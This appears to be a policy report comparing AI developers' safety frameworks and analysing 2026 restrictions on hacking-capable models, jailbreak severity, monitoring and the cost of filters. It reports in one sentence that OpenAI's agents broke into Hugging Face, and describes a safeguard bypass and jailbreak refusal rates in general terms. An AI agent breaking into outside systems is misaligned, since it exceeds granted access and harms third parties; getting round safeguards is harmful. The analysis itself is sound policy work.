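Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two weapons thresholds, one for help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and one for help to well-funded teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The current version has no separate threshold for hacking, so Anthropic's best-known restriction of 2026, on Claude Mythos, doesn't correspond to any threshold in the policy.

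Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from foreseeable routes to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need for them. If a model has such a capability, Google decides whether safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

| Framework | Attackers | Observed misuse | Rivals' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical training; well-funded expert teams | Triggers no threshold, though threat intelligence helps Anthropic check its safeguards | Can support a decision to go ahead; if they play a major part, the board and an oversight trust must approve |
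| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices and experts in biology and chemistry; none named for hacking | Informs the threat models, but OpenAI can act without it | Can justify weaker safeguards, under published conditions |
| Google, April 2026 | "Threat actors" who use a released or stolen model | The record of related events counts when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Count at the same stage |

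None of the three companies has to wait for misuse before acting. But Google's use of the historical record needs care, because a record with no misuse in it may only mean that misuse went unnoticed.

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds around a type of attacker, without estimating how many such people exist or would attempt an attack. They consider intent mainly when deciding who gets access to a model. OpenAI's framework, for example, lists giving a model only to people who won't misuse it as one possible safeguard.

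Comparing a single release with rivals' models is sensible, but the practice becomes dangerous if every company uses the others as an excuse. Anthropic used to promise to keep its models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using older versions of some frameworks than this report does. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Unless a company states the probability and size of loss it would accept, outsiders can't check whether its thresholds are in the right place.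 Stelling and colleagues also note that a California law lets the state fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. That is a tiny sum for Anthropic, whose private valuation Fortune (2026) put at roughly $1 trillion, and such fines may encourage companies to write promises too vague to break.

### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos was too good at hacking for a general release. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, describes how the company instead gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. The defenders could then look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

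On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

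The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration.

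If that is right, the order prevented almost no harm from this technique. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* also reported that older models and downloadable Chinese ones could do what the Amazon report described.

The government had a better case for export controls on 12 June than two weeks later, because it did not yet know how far the bypass went. A bypass that opened up all of the model's hacking skills would have been far more serious. Officials reportedly thought export controls were the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic fixed the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said he hoped Fable would return to general release once Anthropic had fixed it. A short, reversible pause can be reasonable on weak evidence.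 But the government could have given Anthropic the details at the start, and nationality is a poor guide to who intends an attack.

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable became available again the next day with a new filter that Anthropic said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised to give government evaluators early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

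Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they played. She proposes a permanent centre where government and AI companies could share classified information about threats. This would help because a company can test its model but may know little about which groups want to misuse it. At present, a company may also risk prosecution if it passes on controlled findings about weapons, so it is safer to say nothing. Hersman would start with biological risks, where there are few known cases to learn from and no established channels for sharing information.

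Anthropic and its partners are also drafting a scale for the severity of a *jailbreak*, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. The scale would rate how much the technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. Observed use matters more on this scale than in Anthropic's main policy. The company's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks.

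### The Five Eyes warning and OpenAI's Astra

While Mythos and Fable were unavailable, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued its June warning. The agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year, even if companies tried to restrict them. CyberScoop puts the usual gap between the leading models and downloadable ones at six to eight months. If that gap held, withholding a model in April would give defenders until October to December to prepare. The agencies' advice was mostly familiar: install updates faster, replace old systems, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, control access and plan for incidents.

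On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Proving that a model can't do something is difficult, and OpenAI took the cautious course of acting before its tests had settled the question.

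The framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued some training under stricter controls while it was still deciding whether Astra had reached that level. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

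The precautions took substantial time and computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the new safeguards sufficient. Two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra broadly, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to approved users. In tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, so OpenAI also relies on filters and account monitoring. The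 company had set the threshold, run the tests and judged the safeguards itself. AISI's results supported the rating, but they came in December, three months after the release. AISI also ran its tests with the safeguards off, so the results couldn't show whether the safeguards were good enough.

### What restrictions cost legitimate users

A security engineer fixing a flaw often has to ask the same questions as a criminal exploiting it. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the filter it added in June flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. When the misalignment monitor pauses a task, ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the company's API stops.

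A service might receive ten million security requests a month, 1,000 of them from attackers. A filter that blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the others would stop 950 harmful requests and about 500,000 legitimate ones. If each harmful request would have caused $10,000 of damage on average, and each mistaken block costs a user $10 in lost time, the filter prevents $9.5 million of damage and costs users $5 million.

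A stricter filter might block 99% of harmful requests and 20% of legitimate ones. It would prevent another $400,000 of damage but cost legitimate users another $15 million. That would not be worth it unless the extra 40 harmful requests it blocks include something much worse. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $10 billion loss, stopping them would be worth $40 million. But if three-quarters of blocked attackers switched to another model, even the first filter would prevent only about $2.4 million of damage and would not be worth its cost.

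Programmes for trusted users reduce mistaken blocks, but someone has to choose whom to trust. Large American companies are easy to vet. A small foreign hospital or an independent researcher may wait much longer for access, although attackers can target them just as easily. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to expand Mythos 5 access to more of its domestic and international partners.

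### Restriction or resilience

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) argues that restrictions, even though they may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, are justified when the possible harm is great, other measures are insufficient, and there is a targeted way to intervene. These conditions rule out a general ban on capable models but could support limits on particular users or kinds of help. Restrictions can also apply outside AI. An AI-designed toxin is harmful only if someone can make and spread it, so controls on chemicals may stop an attack whichever model the attacker used.

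One reason to invest in resilience is that people are bad at predicting threats. Richard Danzig, who led the study of Aum Shinrikyo, argued in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that security planners will keep failing to foresee threats and should prepare to be wrong. The biology experts' forecasts about the virology test, which were too late, and AISI's surprise at how soon models beat its hardest hacking range also support this. Good backups and quick updates help against many attackers, including those missing from threat models. They also remain useful after a false alarm, whereas a restriction that proves unnecessary makes people less willing to accept the next one.

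In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Slow change could give society time to adapt, but it also hurts defenders, because a gang of ten can adopt a new tool much faster than a hospital can replace its old computers.

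The value of a restriction therefore depends on what defenders do while it lasts. If they fix 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 53% will still be open to attack after a six-month delay, compared with 89% if they fix only 2% a month. In hacking, where downloadable models soon catch up, most of the effort should probably go into fixing systems faster, with restrictions giving defenders a head start.

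The case for early restrictions is stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, even though the evidence about who would misuse the models is weaker. A software company can send out an update overnight, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, and an epidemic can't be undone. Fewer people also have a legitimate need for the most dangerous kinds of help, so a filter can be narrower and block less useful work.
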